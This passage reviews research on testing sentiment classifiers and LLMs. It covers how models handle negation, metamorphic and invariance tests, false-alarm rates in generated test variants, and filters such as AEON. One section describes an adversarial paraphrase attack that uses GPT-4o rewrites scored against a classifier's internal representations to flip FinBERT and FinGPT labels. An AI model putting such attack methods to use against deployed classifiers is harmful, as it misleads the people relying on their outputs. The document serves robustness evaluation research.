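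Some failures in GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may also be due to chance, because both ran at a setting that makes their output vary between runs. In an extra experiment, the prompt warned GPT-5 what kind of change had been made to the text. For sentences changed to the passive, this lowered $U$ on sentiment by one percentage point, and the warnings had no consistent benefit across all tasks.

### Paraphrases of financial news

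Financial sentiment classifiers label company news as good, bad or neutral for investors. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used paraphrases from GPT-4o to attack two of them: FinBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned on financial text, and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published their study in 2026, and tommijohnsen's review of that version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the method and results.

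GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, and the attack scores each one by a ratio of two similarities:

$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to GPT-4o}}{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to the classifier}}$$

A high score means that the two sentences are close in meaning by GPT-4o's measure but far apart in the classifier's internal representation. The attack tests the three highest-scoring paraphrases.

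According to tommijohnsen, this attack lowered accuracy on the Financial Phrase Bank, a set of labelled news sentences, from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT. The starting accuracies are probably inflated, because both models had been trained on these sentences. FinBERT's label changed for 30% of the sentences and for about half of those in two datasets it had not been trained on. The accuracies after the attack are worst-case figures, like those from a synonym search.

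The check on the labels is weak because GPT-4o both writes each paraphrase and confirms that it keeps the sentiment. In a master's thesis on the same kind of attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, Can Türetken (2024) presents it as an advantage that no human sentiment labels are needed. Doing without them makes the attack cheaper, but if GPT-4o misjudges a paraphrase, nothing else in the procedure will catch the mistake.

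Errors of this kind matter most when a label changes from positive to neutral, FinGPT's most common change. If a paraphrase replaces "rose to" with "reached", some readers might also find the result neutral. FinBERT made errors that are harder to excuse. It labelled sentences negative when a company's net loss "fell" instead of "narrowed", although both words describe a smaller loss, which is good news. It also labelled a neutral forecast negative when sales were expected "to fall between" two figures.

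tommijohnsen concludes that the classifiers react to words like "rose" and "fell" without working out what the numbers mean. The two examples above fit this well, but the review's opening example does not. There, a classifier misses the good news in "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", which contains both "increased" and "up". Sensitivity to individual words can't be the whole explanation.

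The attack requires access to the classifier's internal representations, which are needed to compute the score, so access to GPT-4o is not enough to carry it out, contrary to what the review says. Leippold and Turetken themselves call it a "white-box" attack, the usual term for one that uses a model's internals.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, provide some independent support for the size of the effect. They generated paraphrases with the same method for 185 Phrase Bank sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly. They then drew candidates at random and recorded how often at least one changed the label:

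| Paraphrases per sentence | Sentences with a changed label |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 25 | 31% |
| All (typically 35) | 39% |

The 31% is close to the 30% in the review, though the procedures differ, and here too a similarity score from another model replaced human judgement. If four random paraphrases change the label of 11% of sentences, one random paraphrase must change between about 3% and 11%. That range is the relevant one for an ordinary flip rate, and it is far below 39%. If all paraphrases were equally likely to change the label, going from 4 to 25 would have raised the rate to about 52%, so the failures must cluster in certain sentences.

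Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose a way to predict which sentences these are. A sentence is fragile if it lies close to the boundary between two labels, or if small changes of meaning push it quickly towards that boundary. They combine the two in a single number:

$$Z(x) = \frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt{\Sigma(x)}}$$

Here $\gamma(x)$ is the distance from the sentence to the boundary in the classifier's internal representation. $\Sigma(x)$ is the square of the furthest that a rewording can move the sentence towards the boundary per unit of change in meaning, as measured by a separate encoder. A low $Z$ marks a fragile sentence. Given one sentence with a label-changing paraphrase and one without, $Z$ ranked the pair correctly about 91% of the time. It is much less useful for estimating how many sentences will fail, since it implied that paraphrases could flip up to 97% of them, while the search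 found label-changing paraphrases for only 39%. The gap is due partly to the approximation behind $Z$ and partly to the search, which tried few paraphrases that moved a sentence straight towards the boundary, so a sentence that survives 35 paraphrases may still fail on another.

FinBERT is sensitive to wording, but its labels often stay the same when the meaning changes. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026), reversing key financial indicators in 317 news sentences left FinBERT's label unchanged for 90.85% of them. A low flip rate on paraphrases could therefore come from a classifier whose predictions hardly depend on the financial facts.

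## Reversing the sentiment with negation and antonyms

Changing "The food was good" to "The food was not good" or "The food was bad" should make the prediction more negative, so both rewrites call for a directional test. It is usually obvious which way the prediction should move, but less clear how far. Many tests are based on the assumption that "not" turns a sentence into its exact opposite, so a classifier can fail them by correctly predicting a smaller change.

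### How far "not" moves the sentiment

In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) collected human judgements of words on their own and after negators such as "not", "never" and "cannot". People saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the share of times they picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so scores run from −1 to 1.

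They then checked two rules that sentiment software has commonly used. One reverses the sign of a word's score:

$$s(\text{not } w) = -s(w)$$

The other moves the score towards the opposite end by a fixed amount $b$:

$$s(\text{not } w) = s(w) - \operatorname{sign}(s(w)) \times b$$

Neither rule fits well. Negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791, but the effect varied widely between words. "Good", "easy" and "better" have similar scores (0.556, 0.598 and 0.486), but "never good" scored −0.542, "never easy" −0.112 and "never better" 0.666. The last score is presumably positive because people use the phrase when things are excellent.

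For "not" alone, the average change was −0.959 for positive words and +0.735 for negative ones. The table below applies these averages to the measured score for "good" and to invented scores for "bad" and "terrible":

| Word | Score | With "not", by the average change | With "not", by the reversal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.56 | −0.40 | −0.56 |
| bad | −0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| terrible | −0.85 | −0.12 | 0.85 |

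The reversal rule rates "The food was not terrible" as higher praise than "The food was good". Applying the average change instead puts it close to neutral, which seems much more sensible. This estimate is rough, because strong words tend to move further than mild ones and tone matters too (some people use "not bad" as real praise). The method in *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) still uses the reversal rule, multiplying a word's score by −1 when a negator modifies it.

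An experiment with a different design also found that negation does not fully reverse an adjective's meaning. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, asked 78 people to rate phrases such as "not good" by moving a cursor along a scale, for instance from "bad" to "good". People first moved the cursor towards "good" and then towards "bad", but on average they stopped short of where they placed "bad" itself. Their ratings also varied more for negated phrases than for phrases without negation. A second group of 55 people, who got no feedback on their ratings, showed the same pattern.

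Averaged over people and over six pairs of opposites, the ratings support this order:

$$s(\text{bad}) < s(\text{not good}) < s(\text{not bad}) < s(\text{good})$$

A tester can require a classifier to follow this order without specifying the correct scores. People may disagree about whether a single violation is an error, but frequent violations indicate a problem with the classifier.

Labels are harder to test than scores. Changing "good" to "not good" should remove a positive label, and with most wordings the new label should be negative. "Not terrible" could reasonably be neutral. If the classifier offers only "positive" and "negative", "The food was not terrible" has no clearly correct label, and a test that requires the label to flip partly measures whether the classifier's output matches the tester's guess. Requiring only that the positive score rise when "not" is added is safer.

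### Scope, double negation and neutral clauses

In linguistics, the cue is the negating expression, and the scope is the part of the sentence it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests LLMs by having them mark the scope of a given "not", "no" or "n't". In "The room wasn't clean but the bed was comfortable", the scope of "n't" includes the room but not the bed. A classifier that got the scope wrong might treat the whole sentence as a complaint.

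The negation cue can also be some distance from the word it affects. In "I don't think the food was good", "n't" is attached to "do", but most readers take the sentence to mean that the writer thinks the food was not good. It is a little softer than "The food was not good", but still negative. The right comparison is with "I think the food was good", which should score higher.

A double negation doesn't always have the same tone as the plain positive, even when the two are logically equivalent. "It isn't true that the food wasn't good" implies that the food was good, but its writer is probably answering a complaint rather than recommending the restaurant. "Not unpleasant" is also weaker than "pleasant". The Turkish method leaves a word's score unchanged when two negators occur in a row, so it overstates how positive sentences like these are. A more cautious test checks that "It isn't true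 that the food wasn't good" scores higher than "The food wasn't good".

Negation sometimes leaves the sentiment unchanged. "This is a private aircraft" and "This is not a private aircraft" are both neutral, so this pair calls for an invariance test. Reviews contain many such neutral clauses. Changing "We sat outside and the food was excellent" to "We didn't sit outside and the food was excellent" reverses a fact about the visit but not the opinion. A program that adds "not" to every sentence will therefore reverse some opinions, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so no single expected label fits every result.

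### Antonyms and negated verbs

Replacing "good" with "bad" mainly tests a classifier's vocabulary. Even a classifier that just adds up word scores will pass if both words are on its list. Negating the verb leaves "good" in the sentence, so the classifier has to combine it with the negation to get the answer right. An antonym test can also reasonably be stricter than a negation test. It can require a negative label for "The food was bad", whereas "The food was not bad" only needs to score higher than "The food was bad".

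*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) makes a related distinction between words such as "refuse", which carry a negative meaning on their own, and words such as "slow", which oppose another word only in comparison. This makes antonyms harder to generate than they look. The opposite of a "light" jacket may be a heavy one or a dark one. Swapping "small" for "large" also has no fixed effect on sentiment, because the effect can depend on the noun. Most customers like a larger portion but not a larger bill.

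Some software treats a negated word and its antonym as equivalent. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes a cleaning step that finds a negation word, looks up an antonym for the next word and replaces both words with the antonym. "Not bad" might become "good", which is too strong. Applied literally, the step also fails on "I don't think the food was good", because the word after "don't" is "think" rather than "good".

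A test can also be built on the assumption that "not negative" means "positive". Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models could detect duplicate questions, a different task from classifying sentiment. They expected models to treat "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" as duplicates. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa failed on 81.6% and 88.6% of such pairs, but some of these failures are debatable because a person who is not negative may not be positive.

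Negating a verb often means changing other words in the sentence. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) wrote rules that use a parse to find the main verb. If the verb has an auxiliary, the rules attach the negation to it, so "The store is closed" becomes "The store isn't closed". If it has none, they add the right form of "do" and put the verb in its base form, so "I went to the store" becomes "I did not go to the store". The rules also change "already" to "yet" and "some" to "any". Rezaei and Blanco checked 100 outputs by hand and found that 96 correctly added or removed negation. The share that reverse a sentiment may be lower, because some sentences, such as "I went to the store", express none.

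Rezaei and Blanco also tried prompting Llama 2 and GPT-4 for this task, but both models kept making extra edits that preserved the original meaning. The researchers suspect this happened because the sentences came from Wikipedia and the models tend to avoid generating false statements. This may be less of a problem with reviews, which express opinions.

The rules for negating a sentence depend on the language. Turkish can negate a verb with a suffix, as in "Beğendim" ("I liked it") and "Beğenmedim" ("I did not like it"), so a program that only inserts a separate word cannot produce this common form of negation.

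### Commercial services in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known negation tests on paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. They tested the services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The figures are now old, and the services have probably changed a lot since.

Most of these tests are not directional in the strict sense. They use templates, fixed sentences with slots for words such as "food" and "poor", and each template has an expected label. Ribeiro and colleagues call them minimum functionality tests. The failure rates, in percent, were:

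| Example | Expected label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is a private aircraft. | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
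| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The expected labels are sensible. A classifier passes if it labels "The food is not poor" either positive or neutral, so it doesn't have to reverse the sentiment fully. Google's service still failed on more than half of these sentences.

The first row is a control for the second. Amazon's service got nearly all the plain neutral sentences right but failed 74.2% of the negated ones, so negation was clearly the problem. BERT and RoBERTa failed most of the neutral sentences with or without negation. They had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", so their high failure rates in the second row are weak evidence about negation.

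The distance between the negation and the opinion seems to have mattered a great deal. All three services failed on nearly every sentence that had neutral words between the two or the negation at the end. RoBERTa did far better on both kinds of sentence, even though it was trained on film reviews and the test sentences are about air travel.

BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contain negation, close to their overall accuracy. These scores don't necessarily show that the models can handle negation. Rezaei and Blanco point to earlier studies of other language tasks in which deleting the negation often left the correct label unchanged. If the same is true of many film-review sentences, a classifier can ignore "not" and still score well on them.

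### Similar sentences with very different accuracies

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, looked for failures more systematically. They had Llama 2 7B write 100,000 sentences and compared its sentiment predictions with those of two classifiers. One was a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on SST-2, and the other was a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets. People then studied the 10,000 sentences with the largest disagreements and turned the patterns they found into templates. On ordinary SST-2 sentences, the DistilBERT model was 91.0% accurate and the RoBERTa-large model was 92.4% accurate.

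Their accuracies on the negation templates, in percent, include these:

| Template, with example words | Expected label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful. | positive | 99.79 | 100.0 |
| I don't think this book is awful. | positive | 46.92 | 70.52 |
| I don't find anything awful to say about this book. | positive | 38.27 | 100.0 |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book. | positive | 5.95 | 91.50 |
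| It isn't true that this book isn't nice. | positive | 0.00 | 76.87 |
| This book is not nice. | negative | 100.0 | 99.43 |
| I don't think this book is nice. | negative | 99.40 | 100.0 |
| I can't find anything nice to say about this book. | negative | 88.65 | 99.20 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't awful. | negative | 35.08 | 97.52 |

The accuracies of 46.92% and 70.52% are for sentences of the form "I don't think this book is awful", with various nouns and negative adjectives, not for negation in general. Both classifiers were almost always right on sentences of the form "This book is not awful".

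Both classifiers have only two labels, and "I don't think this book is awful" is faint praise at best, so labelling it "negative" is wrong by the template's standard but not absurd. DistilBERT's inconsistency is harder to justify. It labelled "This book is not awful" positive almost every time, but labelled "I don't think this book is awful", which means nearly the same, negative about 53% of the time. If Zhao and colleagues filled both templates with the same words, at least 52.9% of the pairs would fail an invariance test, whatever the correct label is.

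DistilBERT may often apply only one negation when a sentence contains two. This would explain why it always labelled "It isn't true that this book isn't nice" negative and labelled the version with "awful" positive about 65% of the time.

Classifiers handled negated negative words worse than negated positive ones, so bias tests that use negation to balance favourable and unfavourable sentences may introduce a new imbalance.

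A writer can also reverse a sentiment without negating any verb. On sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong.", DistilBERT was 2.78% accurate and RoBERTa 10.17%. With "nice" in place of "awful", their accuracy rose to 44.84% and 57.29%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data had more examples of the second kind because film critics report disappointments more often than pleasant surprises. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar weakness with questions that the writer answers with "No", as in "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." The five models they tested failed on between 54.8% and 96.8% of these.

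These accuracies don't estimate how often a classifier mishandles negation in real reviews, because Zhao and colleagues chose the patterns for the trouble they gave the classifiers, much as a synonym search picks the most damaging replacement. One of their templates produced 4,814 sentences, but these all share one structure, so the result is precise for that structure and provides little evidence about others.

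### A score of 28.5% on negation

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, used about 200 short reviews to test a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. The label stayed the same for 100% of the variants with synonyms, 98.5% of those with a typing error and 96.5% of those with a changed word order. When they added a negation, the classifier correctly changed its label in only 28.5% of cases, a rate they call flip accuracy. They conclude that the model relies on words such as "good" and often fails to process "not".

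That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results in *SYNTHEVAL*, because a classifier that usually ignored "not" could not have achieved them. A DistilBERT model fine-tuned on the same dataset was 100% accurate on "This book is not nice" and 99.79% accurate on "This book is not awful".

The inserted negations are a more likely explanation. A program added them with simple templates, and one result was "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which is ungrammatical and leaves it unclear what the "not" applies to. Another variant said it's "a not bad thing" when a movie has about as much substance as its end credits. Karanam and Bhargav also give "The movie was not good and entertaining" as a case where the sentiment should reverse, but it could mean that the film was entertaining without being good.

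Suppose that a share $q$ of the inserted negations really reverse the sentiment. If the classifier flips its label on a share $a$ of these and a share $e$ of the others, the overall share of flips is

$$F = qa + (1 - q)e$$

With $q = 0.3$, $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0$, $F$ is 28.5%. A very good classifier could therefore get this score on a poor set of variants. Karanam and Bhargav do not report how many of the negations reversed the sentiment, so readers cannot calculate $a$ from their result.

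The scoring may also contain a mistake. The list of sample violations includes the two garbled sentences above, whose labels both changed from negative to positive. The test requires the label to change, so these should count as passes. If the calculation contains the same mistake, 28.5% could be the share of labels that did *not* change. But the mistake may be only in the list.

The perfect score on synonyms is also somewhat suspect. The program replaced words from a predefined list, for example "good" with "great". If a review contains none of the listed words, the "variant" is identical to the original and is bound to pass. Karanam and Bhargav do not report how many reviews changed, and the classifier's confidence moved by only 0.0011 on average. The score shows that the classifier tolerated these particular replacements, which is a much weaker result than stability under synonyms in general.

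The sample violations for word order include "seems it like i have been waiting" and "script the kicks in", so the program apparently swapped the first two words of some reviews. This tests tolerance of garbled text more than tolerance of restructured sentences. In the second review, the critic complains of a "distended pace and foot-dragging rhythms". The classifier labelled it positive before the swap and negative after it, so the reported failure probably corrected a mistake.

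Rules like Rezaei and Blanco's would avoid most of the broken sentences. People could then relabel each variant, as they did for the negated sentences in Otmakhova and colleagues' *FLUKE*, and the tester could report $a$ and $e$ separately.

### Why a model may respond too weakly

The clearest evidence on how models handle negation comes from question answering and sentence completion, not sentiment analysis. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, including some about images. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the model. Recent commercial models have the problem too, with GPT-5.6 Luna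 repeating its answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues looked for the reason inside four open models and found that negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type ("Paris"). The same changes occurred when a model repeated itself, but they were smaller. In one component of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the words that point to the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

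Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar mismatch between a model's internal response and its output. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared each model's scores for a right and a wrong next word. Accuracy was 91.8% to 96.5% on the versions without negation but only 45.2% to 57.6% on the negated ones, which is close to chance. Yet in 95.1% to 97.8% of cases, adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right word, though often not by enough to change which word scored higher.

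Zhou and colleagues attribute this to competing mechanisms. The middle layers of the network build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" or "liquid", while attention in later layers promotes words that often occur with the original idea. Switching off the later attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64.2% and 68.7%, though many errors remained. The gains may be somewhat inflated because they chose the best place to switch off attention for each model.

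A sentiment classifier could also respond to a negation without changing its label. For example, adding "not" to "The food was wonderful" might lower the positive probability from 0.99 to 0.60, which leaves the label positive. A test that requires the label to flip would record a failure, while a test that requires only a lower score would record a pass. Reporting both results would show whether the classifier ignored the negation or gave it too little weight.

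Differences between the tasks and models may weaken the comparison. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and the question has countless correct answers, whereas a sentiment classifier assigns one of a few labels and its training data usually includes many negated opinions. The models that Zhou and colleagues studied also generate text one word at a time, unlike encoders such as DistilBERT.

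Training can make a model respond more strongly to negation. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences further when it had been more confident in the original answer. On benchmarks they had not trained it on, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and general ability barely fell. They did not test whether this also improves sentiment labels.

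If weak suppression is also the main cause of failures in sentiment classifiers, those failures should be concentrated among sentences that the classifier first labelled with high confidence. But in the *SYNTHEVAL* results, DistilBERT's accuracy with negative adjectives ranged from 5.95% to 99.79% across templates with a single negation, which suggests that sentence structure also matters a great deal. A tester could separate the two causes by putting mild and strong adjectives into each of several structures and comparing how much the score changes.

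## Checking that a generated variant is a valid test

Karanam and Bhargav's 28.5% on negation probably reflects their badly inserted negations more than the classifier. Every study that generates variants automatically risks false alarms, which are reported failures caused by a faulty test rather than by the classifier. Researchers who have looked for them have usually found many.

### A changed label or an unlikely sentence

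A variant is not a valid test if its correct label differs from the one the test assumes, or if nobody would write it. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the first problem, in which a program changed a film review's "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork". An invariance test, which expects the label to stay the same, reports a failure when a classifier correctly labels the second sentence positive.

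Directional tests can go wrong in the opposite way, by changing too little, as when a program negates a neutral clause.

As with synonyms, a change of meaning matters only if it affects the sentiment. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in a review that calls a film nice leaves the review positive, so the test is still valid.

Unnatural variants are a separate problem. One generated customer review in the same study begins "My gone to work this weekend to do an oil change". A classifier that misjudges the sentiment of such a text has made a real mistake, but customers are unlikely to encounter it. Odd wording can also make the sentiment unclear. Another program changed "worthy of our respect" to "costly of our respect", which Huang and colleagues read as negative, though it barely means anything.

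### How many reported failures are false alarms

Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 variants with four methods. The first combined words with similar embeddings, and the second used a masked language model. The third, which produced the "sparkling patchwork", took words from a knowledge base and applied no filter. The fourth used simple edits released by Ribeiro and colleagues, such as contractions and changed names. The starting texts came from five datasets: two of reviews, two for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and one of question pairs.

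The classifiers, all versions of BERT, failed on 3,262 of the variants. Huang and colleagues sampled 500 of these failures, 100 per dataset, and had three people rate each one. In 44% of cases, most raters gave the variant a different label from the one the test assumed. The raters also judged that 71% of the sampled variants had changed in meaning and 57% were unnatural, while 15% had neither problem.

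The 44% is a share of reported failures, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all generated test cases. Applied to the 3,262 reported failures, it gives an estimated 1,435 false alarms, which would leave about 1,827 real errors. The paper mistakenly states that 1,435 is the number of variants, out of 8,000, that exposed real errors.

Some of the 44% may come from the original labels. People often disagree with a dataset's labels even on unaltered text, and Huang and colleagues did not have the raters label the originals. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) made this comparison in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, using only sentiment data. They showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and variants that had fooled a classifier. The participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the variants. Because they also disagreed with the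 expected label on 11% of the originals, the alterations may explain only 17 percentage points of the 28% disagreement on the variants.

Results differed widely between the methods behind this average. For two methods that use a masked language model, participants gave the expected label to only 55.4% of the variants, which is close to guessing. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the originals. Participants also marked 60.3% of all variants as altered by a computer, which means that many of the variants that kept their sentiment were still unnatural.

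A false alarm share depends on the classifier as well as the variants. Suppose that the correct label has changed in a share $c$ of the variants. The classifier changes its label on a share $a$ of these and on a share $e$ of the rest. In an invariance test, the share of reported failures that are false alarms is

$$A = \frac{ca}{ca + (1 - c)e}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants have changed sentiment, and a classifier responds correctly to 45 of those 50. If it also changes its label on 20% of the other 950, there are 190 real failures and $A$ is 19%. A more stable classifier that also gets 45 of the 50 right, but changes its label on only 2% of the 950, has 19 real failures, and $A$ is 70%. The better the classifier, the larger the share of its reported failures that are false alarms, so a figure measured on BERT in 2022 can't be assumed to hold for a newer model.

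### 561,267 tests on three LLMs

Cho and colleagues provide the largest set of results. They implemented 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, covering sentiment and three other tasks. The average failure rate was 18% overall and about 27% on sentiment. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

Three of the relations applied only to sentiment, with about 3,000 tests each:

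| Change | Expected effect on sentiment | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop becomes an exclamation mark | Stronger | 13% |
| Added emphasising adverb | Stronger | 14% |
| Nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger | 21% |

These expectations are debatable. Writing "FOOD" in capitals doesn't obviously make a compliment stronger, and a review that already has the highest score can't score higher.

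Scores also complicate invariance tests. The tool that ran the experiments, described in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), treats two scores as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other. Replacing "great" with "superb" could reasonably raise a score by more than that, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' repeated runs on one review showed that chance could too.

Cho and colleagues reviewed a sample of failures by hand and judged 62% to be real and 38% to be false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a variant that had changed too much or too little. The paper's introduction confusingly reports a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, but its results section is clear, and Terragni confirms the figure. The paper also gives two sample sizes, 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results.

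The sample included three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that failed thousands of times counted no more than one that failed a handful of times. The 62% is therefore not an estimate for all the failures.

Rerunning failed tests helps to identify chance variation, but the variants need a separate check. Keeping only the failures that recur would probably discard a larger share of the real failures than of the false alarms caused by bad variants. Among the failures reviewed by hand, 21% of the real ones recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of those false alarms. Requiring a failure in at least six of the ten runs would have kept 54% of the real failures and 81% of those false alarms. A variant with the wrong expected label has it in every run, so a model that labels the variant correctly will be marked as failing every time.

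### Scoring the edited words and the fluency

Huang and colleagues' method, AEON, gives each variant separate scores for meaning and naturalness. Ordinary similarity measures often miss a changed label because most of the words are the same. Swapping "frustrating" and "sparkling" changes one of the six words in the film review, and the swap would affect the average even less in a long review.

AEON therefore compares the text around each edit. It finds the words that differ, takes a patch of five tokens (words or pieces of words) centred on each one, and turns the patches into lists of numbers with BERT. These numbers depend on the context, which helps with words that have several senses. For example, "charged" and "indicted" are near-synonyms in a courtroom but not in a question about charging an iPhone. The score for meaning is

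$$\text{Sim}(x, x') = 0.1\,m + 0.2\,p + 0.7\,t$$

where $m$ is the similarity of the least similar pair of patches, $p$ is the average over all the patches and $t$ is the similarity of the whole texts. When a program replaced "powerful" with "terrible" in a favourable film review, the score was 0.58, far below the threshold of 0.87 for sentiment.

To score naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn and has BERT predict it from the rest of the sentence. It then combines the lowest and the average probability of the actual tokens:

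$$\text{Nat}(x') = 0.6 \min_i P(x'_i \mid x'_{\setminus i}) + 0.4 \operatorname*{mean}_i P(x'_i \mid x'_{\setminus i})$$

A variant passes if this score is above 0.21. The "terrible" variant passes with 0.22, which is reasonable because the sentence is fluent and only its label is wrong. But a single unpredictable token can bring the minimum close to zero, and the average must then exceed about 0.53 for the variant to pass. The filter may therefore reject good sentences that contain an unusual name, which is a particular concern when the variants are group swaps.

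AEON's score for meaning worked much better than its score for naturalness. Given one review variant that people considered consistent with its original and one that they did not, AEON scored the consistent one higher 82% of the time for film reviews and 84% for Yelp reviews. For naturalness, the figures were 59% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Applying both thresholds reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. The lower figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same rated variants. They also don't report how many real failures the filter discarded.

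Filtering can also matter for training. When Huang and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews plus randomly chosen variants, accuracy fell quickly as the share of variants grew. Models retrained with AEON's highest-ranked variants stayed more accurate, presumably because fewer of the added examples had wrong labels.

### Entailment in both directions

A sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) filter generated variants with a model trained to recognise entailment. They use it to check both whether the original sentence entails the variant and whether the variant entails the original.

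One direction is not enough. "The food was excellent, but the waiter was rude" entails "The food was excellent", so a check from original to variant would accept the shorter sentence even though the complaint has gone. Checking only from variant to original would allow the opposite mistake, because a variant can add a complaint and still entail everything in the original. Chen and Besenk take the lower of the two probabilities:

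$$M(x, x') = \min\left(P(x \text{ entails } x'),\; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\right)$$

Their second filter measures fluency with GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and the filter rejects a variant if

$$\log \frac{\text{perplexity}(x')}{\text{perplexity}(x)} > 0.3$$

Comparing a variant with its original is better than using a fixed threshold, because it doesn't penalize the variant for clumsy wording that was already in the genuine review.

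The entailment threshold is surprisingly low, at 0.08. Chen and Besenk chose it from a curve showing how many failures survived at each threshold, without using human labels. In one of their examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" became "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Few readers would call the new sentence praise, but it passes both filters, with an entailment score of 0.65 and a perplexity shift of 0.25.

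People recruited online then judged a sample of variants from three tasks: film-review sentiment, news topics and software issue reports. Of the variants that passed the entailment filter, 94.7% had kept their label, compared with 82% of all those judged. The filter also rejected 66 of the variants that had kept their label, or about 27%.

Even if only 5% of variants are bad, they can outnumber the real failures. In one test on film reviews, an LLM deleted or weakened the word with the most influence on the prediction. This changed DistilBERT's label in 7.1% of cases before filtering and 2.5% after it. If 5% of the accepted variants had changed sentiment, every remaining failure could in principle be a false alarm. The 5% is an average over all the tasks and methods, so it may not apply here. Still, weakening the most influential word is a risky way to test invariance, because that word often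 carries the sentiment.

Deleting the word produced an even larger gap, with label changes in 17.6% of cases before filtering and 1.7% after. Chen and Besenk conclude that unfiltered tests greatly overstate how brittle models are. Unfiltered tests probably do overstate it, but the filters also reject valid variants, so some of the failures they removed were real.

### Human review and models that check their own work

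Most of the better-documented human reviews come from tasks other than sentiment. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of AI agents that follow instructions, has a design worth copying. Three people independently reviewed 328 paraphrases before anyone ran the agents, without being told which answer would favour the benchmark. They judged that 97.3% kept the original task. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how LLMs respond to reworded prompts, included deliberately faulty paraphrases among the items for human review. This helps catch careless reviewers, who could otherwise get nearly everything right by approving every item.

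For sentiment, reviewers could label each variant on its own, without seeing the classifier's output or the expected label. Mixing in unaltered originals, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, would show how much disagreement there is before any text is altered.

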